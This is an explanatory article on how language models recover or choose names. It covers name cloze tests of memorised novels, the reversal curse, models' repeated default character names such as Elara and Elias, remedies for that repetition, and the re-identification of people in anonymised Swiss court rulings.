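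Being unable to recover the group from a model's texts doesn't show that the model is fair either. For example, a model might advise 60% of the users in one group to see a doctor, but only 50% of those in another group of the same size with the same symptoms. Someone guessing the group from the answer would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet the model would advise ten fewer users in every hundred in the second group to see a doctor.

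## Guessing names removed from published books

When a model writes about Donald or Maria, it also writes the clues to the name, so it is hard to tell whether those clues come from memory, stereotype or habit. In a published novel, both the text and the name existed before the model, and Chang and colleagues used this to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised. Scholars who use the models to study literature need to know which books were in the training data, which OpenAI does not disclose.

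### How name cloze works

The researchers collected 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020, including older classics, bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, genre fiction, novels by Black authors, and novels from English-speaking countries other than the United States and Britain. They used a program that finds names to extract passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book. Each passage consisted of complete sentences and contained one person's name and no other named person, place or organisation. The researchers then drew 100 of these passages at random from each book.

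They then replaced the name with a gap and sent the passage to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in its training data, that the missing word was a single proper name, and that it had to guess even if it was unsure. They included two solved examples to show the format. One was "Stay gold, _, stay gold", with the answer "Ponyboy", the narrator of S. E. Hinton's *The Outsiders*. A book's score is the percentage of its 100 passages for which the model gave the right name. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between books mean little.

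Chang and colleagues chose names because names are much harder to work out from the context than ordinary words. The test also needs only the model's answer, which mattered because OpenAI did not give outsiders the probabilities its models assigned to words.

Without knowledge of the books, the task is almost impossible. Always guessing "Mary", the most frequent name in the collection, would be right for 0.6% of the passages. The team member who tried the test without outside help scored 0%. BERT, an older model trained to fill in gaps, scored close to 0% on every book but one.

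### Which books GPT-4 knew

GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter book, 70% in Jane Austen's *Emma* and 57% in George Orwell's *1984*. GPT-3.5 restored only 82%, 43%, 10% and 30%, respectively. These books are unusual compared with the averages for each category.

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
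| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language novels from other countries | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 guessed only two or three names in every hundred correctly for most modern fiction. Always guessing "Mary" would do worse, but a model that picked names to suit the period and setting might match GPT-4 without having seen the books.

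Books with high scores tend to appear widely on the web. Chang and colleagues searched Google for a string of ten consecutive words from each of ten passages per book and counted the results. The average was 2,590 for *Alice* and 3,074 for the first Harry Potter book, which is still in copyright. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Bing and two large collections of training text gave broadly similar correlations, although the correlation for later books was only 0.21 in one of the collections.

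Many of the copyrighted passages appeared as short quotations on review sites and in study guides, so a model could have learned parts of a novel without being trained on the whole book. The researchers do not conclude that web copies caused the memorisation. Popular books also appear in more libraries, academic articles and training collections, and any of these could have supplied the text.

When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 guessed wrong, they gave names typical of high-scoring books more often than names typical of low-scoring ones. The researchers took names typical of the 10% of books with the highest scores and an equal number typical of the 10% with the lowest, then compared how often each group appeared among the wrong answers for other books. The logarithm of the ratio was 1.37 for GPT-4 and 1.34 for GPT-3.5. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a wrong guess was almost four times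 as likely to be a name from the first group as from the second.

This tendency can also inflate the scores for those same books. A model that tends to guess "Alice" when its confidence is low will often be right about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

### From a restored name to a memorised book

Name cloze is better evidence of memorisation than a classifier's success on generated text, which shows only that the texts for different names differ. In name cloze, the model does not influence the wording of the passage. If the passage gives a human reader no clue to the name and the model still supplies it, the model must have used information from outside the passage.

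Stereotypes do not explain the high scores well. A passage may make it obvious that the missing name is a woman's, but that leaves hundreds of possible names. General skill at guessing names does not explain the scores well either, because GPT-4 did much better on *1984* than on an ordinary bestseller.

Two further results support this reasoning. BERT did well on only one book, *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it scored 13%. BERT's training data is public, and the researchers found the novel in a copy of it. *OWL*, the 2025 study that reused the test, also tried it on books published in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and accuracy was close to zero.

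A high score therefore means the model learned something about the book, which could be the exact words of the passage, the plot, or just the name of the main character.

### Recognising a book without having stored the passage

A model can answer "Alice" for every passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* just by knowing that the book with the Mad Hatter and the talking rabbit is about a girl called Alice. Even a score of 98% on the 100 passages therefore does not show that the model has stored any of them.

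How far this strategy gets depends on how often the main character's name is the missing one. Suppose a model has no memory of individual passages, but recognises the book in a fraction r of them and then always gives the main character's name. If that name is the answer in a fraction m of the passages, and the model is wrong whenever it fails to recognise the book, then

expected score = r × m

If r = 0.9 and m = 0.6, which are invented values, the score is 54%, the same as GPT-4's score on *Anne of Green Gables*. The fairest baseline for a book is therefore to always guess its most frequent name. Always guessing "Mary", which scores 0.6%, is a baseline for a guesser who doesn't know which book the passage comes from.

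Minor characters are harder for such a model, but knowing the plot may be enough. GPT-4 filled the gap in *Fifty Shades of Grey* with "Kate", and it could not have found that name by guessing the heroine, Ana. Kate is the flatmate who falls ill and sends Ana to do the interview in her place, which any summary of the first chapter is likely to mention. GPT-4 might have remembered the sentence, or it might have recognised the scene and worked out whom Ana would be cursing.

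In another experiment, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from a novel and asked it to estimate when the book was published. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for those with the lowest. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may simply identify the novel and recall its publication date.

*OWL* deals with the problem in several ways. It uses a more even mix of characters from its 20 novels, because names like Alice were over-represented in the original passages. It tests each passage in English, in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and in new machine translations into six languages, including Sesotho, Maithili and Tahitian, for which the researchers found no published version of the books. It also asks the models to identify the book from the unaltered passage. The table gives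 the results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

| Version of the passage | Restores the missing name | Identifies book and author |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 38.6% | 92.3% |
| Published translations | 19.7% | 83.4% |
| New machine translations | 6.3% | 69.4% |

The last row best separates recognising a book from having memorised its wording. GPT-4o could not have memorised the Sesotho wording of a passage that nobody had translated into Sesotho before. It still recognised the book in more than two thirds of the new translations, so recognition does not require memorised wording. The 6.3% of names it restored must also have come from more general knowledge of the books, perhaps with a few lucky guesses.

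The other 32 points of the English score do not necessarily measure memorised wording, because GPT-4o understands Tahitian less well than English, and a poor machine translation may have lost details that would have helped it find the right character. The gap between recognising a book and naming its character is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the passages used for recognition included the character's name, which the name cloze test hides. When the researchers hid the name in the recognition test too, the average share of English passages identified across all the models fell from 63.8% to 33.6%.

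The researchers also shuffled the words of each passage. A model that relied on exact word order should then have failed almost completely, but name cloze accuracy fell by at most 11.7 points in English. The models may have recognised books by their characteristic vocabulary, which shuffling preserves. Some of the wrong answers also suggest this, because they were names of other characters in the same novel. In those cases the model had probably identified the book but not the passage.

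Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, describe this difference using the psychological terms "verbatim memory", for exact words, and "gist memory", for their meaning. They gave three models, including GPT-4o, excerpts of about 300 words from 40 novels, films and television series, and asked them to name the source. In some versions they changed the characters' names, so that Sheldon and Amy became Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. The Chinese names reduced recognition the most.

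Changing the names also lowered the models' accuracy on questions about the stories by up to about 45%. People's accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points, so the questions had not become harder to answer from the text. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the models' losses to reliance on verbatim memory. Gist memory could equally explain them, because models that no longer recognised a story could not use what they knew of its plot.

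Newer models also seem to depend on characters' names, though less strongly. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models detect insults disguised as politeness, renamed the characters in 170 scenes without changing the dialogue or relationships. Four of the five models tested then scored between 3.5 and 9.7 points lower on questions about the scenes, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max dropped the most.

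### Names that a model can work out or guess

A model can also infer a removed name from the rest of the passage. Chang and colleagues therefore excluded passages that contained another name, and results change a great deal when researchers relax this rule.

Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested name cloze on scientific preprints and Wikipedia articles instead of novels. They took passages of about 500 characters, many containing several names, and hid one name in each. The name could be that of anything, such as a method or an institution. About half of the preprints dated from late 2020, so they were probably in the models' training data. The others appeared between November 2024 and April 2025, after all six models had finished training. If a correct answer were a reliable sign of memorisation, the models should have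 failed on the newer papers.

They did not. GPT-4o restored the name in 61% of the older preprints and 50% of the newer ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64% and 60%. The researchers summarise such pairs with a measure called AUC, which for a yes-or-no test is

AUC = (1 + share right in seen texts − share right in unseen texts) / 2

A perfect test scores 1, and a test that cannot tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. The score is 0.56 for GPT-4o and ranges from 0.48 to 0.56 across all the models and both sources.

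The Wikipedia result deserves less weight because the "unseen" texts were later versions of articles whose earlier versions were probably in the models' training data. GPT-4o restored 80% of the names in both groups, which is expected if the versions shared most of their facts and much of their wording. The preprints are a fairer test, and they show that a capable model can work out many names in technical prose.

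When Janicki and colleagues hid every name in a preprint passage, accuracy fell and a difference between older and newer papers appeared in all six models. GPT-4o restored 39.5% of the names in older papers and 31.6% in newer ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 45.8% and 36.2%. The researchers call this difference their best evidence of memorisation. But papers from 2025 may also mention methods and datasets that did not exist when the models were trained, and whose names the models therefore could not guess.

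These results do not refute the findings about novels. In *OWL*, the models could name almost nobody in books from 2024, so models can recover far fewer names from an unseen novel than from an unseen scientific paper. The text of the high-scoring novels is also repeated thousands of times on the web, and Janicki and colleagues point out that repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Janicki and colleagues also judged each passage on a single answer, which may be correct by luck. Chang and colleagues scored each book on 100 passages, and luck cannot explain the 57 correct names in *1984*.

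Passages from novels can also contain useful clues. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) tests whether Llama 3 can tell which character in a novel is speaking. The paper introduces a separate measure of how well the model had memorised each book. It finds that memorisation did not explain the model's success and credits reasoning instead. In that task the model usually has a scene with named characters to reason from, whereas a name cloze passage has had its only name removed.

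Even a passage with one name can have an easy answer if the author chose a name that models tend to guess anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ANIMASK* while looking for stories that no current model had memorised, so that models could play the characters without remembering how the plot continued. They tried five tests of memorisation on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using English short stories published in 2026 and unpublished Chinese drama scripts. One test was name cloze with passages of about 50 words. In the others, the models had to identify a story from its opening, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending, or say what they knew about a story from its title.

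Some stories failed a test even though the models were very unlikely to have seen them. Zhang and colleagues checked each failure by hand and found no sign that a model had memorised the text. Some failures came from names that are easy to guess, and others came from scene headings that every script repeats or from technical faults that disappeared on a second run. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its missing names.

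A good name cloze test therefore needs a control for each name as well as for each book. One could remove names from comparable passages in novels the model has never seen and count how often it guesses "Alice" or "Mary". If it guesses "Alice" in 5% of those passages, a correct "Alice" in Lewis Carroll's book is slightly weaker evidence of memorisation than a correct "Okonkwo" in *Things Fall Apart*, a name the model is unlikely to guess by chance.

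### Why a model may fail to name someone it knows about

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one, because a model can have learned a fact about a person and still be unable to produce the name when given the fact. Berglund and colleagues found this failure, called the reversal curse, in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The cause is left-to-right training. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" makes the film's title more likely after the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains that this training does not directly make the name more likely after the title, because the model never has to predict the name from the title.

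To try to fix the problem, Berglund and colleagues wrote 30 versions of every sentence, showed the model other facts in both orders so that it might learn that facts can be reversed, enlarged the training set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, and tried models of different sizes and families. Accuracy in the untrained direction stayed near zero in every case.

Their test on real celebrities is less conclusive. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and the researchers suspect that sentences starting with the parent are rarer. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. That training cannot be the whole explanation, because early Llama models, which had none, also found the parent much more easily than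 the child.

The same asymmetry can affect name cloze. If a novelist wrote "Kate closed the door and began to cry", a model that had memorised the sentence would have learned to predict the rest of it from "Kate". With the name removed, the model has to work out the name from the words that follow. The task should be easier when the name comes at the end of the passage, because the model then sees the same words before the gap as it did in training. Comparing the scores for early and late gaps would show how much this matters. Until someone does so, GPT-4's score of 2% on a novel does not show that GPT-4 has stored none of it.

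### The reversal curse in newer models

The effect is weaker in recent models but has not disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about each fact in both directions. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and the reverse question would ask which band played its first show at that club.

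When it answered without reasoning first, GPT-5 got 82.9% of the direct questions about stored facts right but only 74% of the reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two. Fame had a larger effect, with Gemini 3 Pro recalling 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% from the least visited. A model may therefore have stored many facts about an obscure person or novel that it does not recall in response to a single question.

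The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the models could choose from four answers. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. A simpler possibility is that a model shown "Oasis" among the options can go from the band to the club, the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches.

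Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, deliberately used this shortcut with four small open models that could rarely name a person's child when given the parent. For each of 512 parents, they listed 64 candidate names, including the right one. They put each candidate into the phrase "[child]'s parent is" and measured the probability the model gave to the parent's name as the next words. They took the candidate that made the parent's name most probable as the answer.

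This method picked a correct child for 87.9% of the parents, compared with less than 2% for random choice. Scoring the children's names directly after "[parent]'s child is" gave at most 74.6%, even with a correction for how common each name is. When the wrong names on the list resembled the right one, these figures fell to 71.3% and 57.2%.

The correction matters because of Bayes' rule:

P(child | parent) ∝ P(parent | child) × P(child)

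If a model's probabilities were consistent, dividing P(child | parent), the probability of the child's name given the parent's, by P(child), the probability of the child's name on its own, would rank the candidates in the same order as P(parent | child). Seo and Lim found that the rankings differed, so the models' associations depend on the order of the names. Without the division, over 90% of the wrong answers were names with a higher P(child) than the right one. For example, the models chose the actor Diego Luna as the child of the actress Susana Dosamantes when candidates were scored by P(child | parent), but chose her daughter, the singer Paulina Rubio, when they were scored by P(parent | child).

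Models also did better when given the famous person's name and asked for the relative's than the other way round, whether the famous person was the child or the parent. This fits Berglund and colleagues' suspicion about word order, since writers usually mention the well-known person before the relatives.

Changing the training method can make models better at reverse questions, but perhaps without giving them a single memory of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the name itself at some point during training. The models' internal states showed little sign of a shared record of each fact, and the two directions seemed to be stored separately.

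Seo and Lim's method suggests a fairer version of name cloze for models whose probabilities are available. Researchers could put each candidate name into the gap and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. This could show that a model had learned to continue from "Kate" to the closed door, even if it would never have answered "Kate" when asked.

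## The names models choose by default

A model that names its own characters may reuse the same few names, and someone who knows those names can often guess correctly without reading the text. If an experimenter or novelist chooses the names instead, the model doesn't affect how common each name is in the test.

### The same names in thousands of stories

Hamilton and Mimno collected their 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small reasoning version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They sent each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The most common names were Elias, in 26.5% of the stories, Mara, in 16.7%, and Elara, in 13.1%.

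The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data, so the researchers could check whether the names were simply common there. They also counted the names in 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives mentions per million words. "Later training" covers instruction tuning, preference alignment and finally reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers.

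| Text | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by all four models | 2,428 | 5,200 | 1,221 |
| Stories by OLMo alone | 893 | 85 | 6,626 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 | 21.7 | 108 |

Mara has a higher rate than Elias but appears in fewer stories, because the stories that contain Mara repeat the name more often.

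Mara and Elara, like Elias, are rare in novels and on the web. All three names are more common in the fiction in OLMo's later training data, but OLMo still used Elara about 61 times as often as that fiction did. Hamilton and Mimno also list the 11 words most typical of the generated stories: the three names, seven occupations and "lighthouse". At least one of these words occurs in 88.3% of the generated stories, but in only 3.9% of the stories in the later training data (3,053 of 78,958).

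The training data may still influence which name a model uses most often. Elara is the most frequent of the three names in both OLMo's later training data and its stories, followed by Elias and then Mara. This order does not appear in the combined figures for the four models, because most mentions of Elias came from Gemini and most mentions of Mara from GPT, whose training data are not public.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio is so high partly because people hardly ever use the name. Hamilton and Mimno found it only six times in 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit. Someone guessing a character's name can't work out from the ratio how many of the model's characters are called Elara.

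### Collision probability

A more useful measure is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it the Slop Ratio, or SR, after "slop", a derogatory term for low-quality AI output. If a collection has N named characters, and c of them have a particular name, then

SR = sum of c(c − 1) over all names / N(N − 1)

Suppose ten stories each have one named character. Four are called Elias, two are called Mara and the other four have names that occur only once. The Eliases contribute 4 × 3 = 12, the Maras contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and the others contribute nothing, so SR is 14/90, or about 16%. Someone who always guessed "Elias" would be right 40% of the time without reading the stories.

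In a large collection, the share of the most common name lies between the collision probability and its square root. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) also use the inverse of the collision probability, which is the number of equally common choices that would give the same collision probability. For example, a collision probability of 10% corresponds to ten equally common names.

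Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, counting some variants of the same model separately. For each story, the model received five things, as pictures or a list of words, and had to include them in a fixed order. With no attempt to vary the names, the average collision probability was 7.3%, which is what about 14 equally common names would give. On average, a model gave its most common name to 20.9% of its characters. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters.

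The collision probability varied widely between models. It was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories. It also varied with the prompt. For Qwen 3.5 9B, it was 13.5% when the model received the five things as words and 1.4% when it received them as pictures. In the four model families that could write with or without reasoning first, the collision probability was slightly higher with reasoning.

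Real-world popularity does not explain which names the models choose. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most popular in the civil registry. In French, only Leo was on both lists. It was the name of 16.6% of the generated characters but only 0.7% of the children born in France in 2020.

### Names as a sign of the model

A default name can reveal a lot about which model wrote a text. In Hamilton and Mimno's figures, Gemini wrote "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, GPT 899 times, OLMo 893 times and Claude nine times. In a mix of equal amounts of text from the four models, 86% of the mentions of Elias would come from Gemini, 99% of the mentions of Mara from GPT and 96% of the mentions of Elara from OLMo.

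These percentages hold only if the text comes from one of the four. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Elara was also the most common name in stories by several Qwen models. A list of overused words is more distinctive than a single name. Paech and colleagues found that such lists are similar within a model family and differ between families.

Some models also use certain names together. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to invent scientists and other experts, alone or in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 often produced Elena Vasquez, sometimes with a colleague called Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert, and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers about two. The most common name from GPT models was Elara Voss, which never appeared in more than 23% of answers and was not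 regularly paired with any other name.

Each percentage comes from only 30 prompts, so it is imprecise. The paper also gives different peaks for Elena Vasquez: 66% in one table, 67% in another and 73% in the text. The first two figures both correspond to 20 of the 30 answers, rounded differently, while 73% would be 22. Even if 20 is correct, the rate over many similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%.

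The evidence that the names belong together is weaker than the paper suggests. When asked for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 60% of its answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the two choices were unrelated, both names would appear in 18% of the answers, or about five out of 30. They appeared together in seven, and the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the names appeared together 26 times and unrelated choices would give about 13. Some of this excess could arise because certain prompts encourage default names in general.

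Default names also change from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4 still used the name Elena Rodriguez in 16% of its answers about one expert, but the name was absent from Sonnet 4.5 and every later version. In Brzozowski and Chung's table, Elena Vasquez fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.5, returned to 30% in Opus 4.5, and was at 6% in Sonnet 4.6 and 10% in Opus 4.7, although their text describes a steady decline. They attribute the overall decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but they have no direct evidence of this, and a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

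The names also appear well outside such tests. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, CERN's research repository, for two journal titles that belong to no real journal, and found 1,655 records with invented publication details. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for that name. Such a name is a reason to suspect that a model wrote the text, but it may not identify which model. One paper on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as authors, although the first is typical of Claude and the second of Gemini.

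### Why a few names dominate

The most detailed explanation concerns the human judgements behind preference alignment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. Leaving out random noise, they model the reward for an answer as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

The base model is the model before its later training, and its probabilities measure how typical an answer is. If α is positive, an answer is rated higher for being typical. To estimate α, the researchers compared helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters preferred typical answers.

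Preference alignment usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally good, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model gives three equally suitable names probabilities of 4%, 2% and 1%. If γ is 3, cubing these probabilities changes their ratio from 4 : 2 : 1 to 64 : 8 : 1. The first name's share of the three rises from 57% to 88%, even though nobody preferred the name itself.

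OLMo's figures fit this pattern surprisingly well. In its later training data, Elara is 2.0 times as frequent as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as frequent as Mara. In OLMo's own stories, these ratios are 7.4 and 10.5, which are roughly the first two raised to the power of 2.7. But this compares only three names, and their frequency in the training data only roughly approximates the base model's probabilities.

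The theory explains how a small lead becomes a large one, but not why Elias had a lead over John in the first place. The ratings were also for helpful answers in general, and people may judge stories differently.

Most of the variety may disappear at a stage other than preference alignment. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3 saved after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

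| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference alignment | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity during instruction tuning, before any preference alignment. Its training examples for that stage came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas the Instruct version also learned from a broader set of sources. On story prompts, the diversity of both versions fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 to about 2.6. An automated judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so developers who select for quality might not notice the loss.

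These results cover whole answers rather than names, but they suggest OLMo could have picked up the name Elara from the models that wrote its training examples. QwQ comes from the same developer as the Qwen models that also favour Elara. Nobody seems to have tested this by retraining OLMo without those examples.

Instruction tuning does not have to reduce diversity. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys, and compared the collision probability of each model's answers with that of the human answers. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means that they repeated themselves more than people did. With enough human examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. The researchers also prove that

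|SR of the model − SR of the target| ≤ √KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text it is supposed to imitate. A model that imitates its examples closely must therefore have about the same variety as the examples. If people wrote them, this is an advantage. If another model wrote them and called every third heroine Elara, close imitation preserves the habit.

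*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case of a model acquiring a verbal habit, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the instruction-tuning data for a later model.

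Default names could arise in the same way, through a small accidental reward and the reuse of generated text, but OpenAI did not investigate names. Hamilton and Mimno speculate about a different cause, which they leave to future research. Many of the stories in OLMo's later training contain adult content or copyrighted characters, and alignment may teach the model to prefer the safest ones, including the lighthouse stories.

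### Bans and other remedies

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that a general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid reduced the average collision probability from about 7.2% to 1.6%. Most of the remaining collisions came from new names that the models used repeatedly. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber, used for 68 characters, with Hemlock, used for 44. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named characters without the list, but with it the model named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

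Total repetition fell by more than three quarters under the bans, so the paper's conclusion that bans merely displace it is too harsh. Bans have another drawback, because models avoid the listed names by inventing strange ones. In English, the share of characters whose name appears in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

Developers can also suppress names while the model is writing. Blocking the first token of "Elara" could block other words that begin with the same token, so Paech and colleagues built a sampler that lets the whole name appear, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This reduces generation speed by 69% to 96%. They also trained a model to prefer alternatives such as "Nadia" or "Freya" where it would have written "Elara", with little loss of quality. A version of Gemma 3 27B with this training had about half the original's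 collision probability in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' test, but "Tiber" was still its most common name.

The most effective method in that test separates naming from writing. The model writes a story with placeholders such as [CHAR_1], then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set. A program tracks how often each name has occurred in the model's ordinary stories and in the current series. In the strictest version, the program chooses the most probable set in which every name has a frequency below 2% in both. The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

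Most of this improvement came from the placeholders and the five sets of names, which reduced the figure to 0.8% without any tracking. Tracking mattered most for persistent default names. In an untracked series by Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara remained the most common name through all 209 stories, given to 9% to 12% of characters, whereas tracking soon removed it.

The 0.4% collision probability understates how often given names collide, because Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne count as different names. About 40% of the names chosen with this method had more than one part. Counting only the first part, the collision probability was 1.0%. The method also needs 3.3 times as many tokens as a single request.

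*Verbalized Sampling* proposes reducing repetition in general by asking a model for several answers with probabilities. In its creative writing tests, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for many answers at once did about as well with Llama 8B, and slightly better with GPT-4o.

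### Default names in a recovery test

Default names raise the base rate that a guesser has to beat. Suppose a researcher hides the names in a model's stories and offers 100 candidates. For an average model in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' study, always guessing its most common name would be right for about 21% of the characters, compared with 1% for guessing at random. The problem does not arise when the experimenter chooses the names and requests the same number of texts for each, as Shwartz and colleagues did.

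Mixing texts from several models can make a classifier appear to have found a link between names and descriptions when it has only identified which model wrote each text. Suppose half the stories come from a model that calls 40% of its characters Elias, and half from a model that calls 40% of its characters Mara. Always guessing "Elias" is right 20% of the time. A classifier that uses only style to tell the two models apart, then guesses the more common name for that model, is right 40% of the time. Testing each model separately, with its most common name as the baseline, avoids this problem.

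A second default name left in the text can also reveal the one the researcher removed. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Opus 4 for pairs of experts, Elena Vasquez appeared in 11 of 30 answers overall, but in 6 of the 8 that mentioned Marcus Chen. The sample is small, but the result is another reason to remove every name before the test.

Even a plot detail that helps identify a name may depend more on the model than on the name. In Gemini's stories, a lighthouse often indicates a character called Elias. But in Hamilton and Mimno's stories, Claude wrote about lighthouses more than twice as often per word as Gemini and almost never called anyone Elias. To test whether the name prompts the lighthouse, a researcher could ask Gemini for stories about an Elias and stories about a Kevin. If both characters turn out to be lighthouse keepers, the lighthouse is a clue that Gemini wrote the story,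 and we learn nothing from it about what the model associates with people called Elias.

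## Identifying real people from texts without names

Guessing the name of a real person in a text can be harmless. Restoring "Bernie" to a text about a senator's wage policy reveals nothing he wanted to hide. Guessing is harmful when it lets a reader connect the text with one particular person and learn something that removing the name was meant to conceal. Swiss courts, for example, remove names from the rulings they publish. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that at least 18 name-change requests in Switzerland over the previous decade followed the re-identification of convicted people.

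Nyffenegger and colleagues point out that even a full name may not identify a person if the first name and surname are as common as Simon and Schmid are in Switzerland. Conversely, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that contains no name but fits only Barack Obama, because it describes the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, born in an island state of that country.

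The clues to a person's identity also depend on whether a text is about them or by them. In a court ruling, the clues are facts about the person, such as an offence or a date. A forum comment may contain no facts about its writer, so the clues are the style, the opinions and the choice of subject. An interview transcript provides both kinds of clue. The descriptions that models generate from a name are about a person, so experiments with rulings, biographies and interviews are the closest comparison.

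### Court rulings and biographies in 2023

Nyffenegger and colleagues gave language models 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knew who the people in the rulings were, so it checked the plausible guesses. The models correctly named one person. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only the 50 most promising rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not present in the text. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy, so we can infer little from this result about what GPT-4 could have done.

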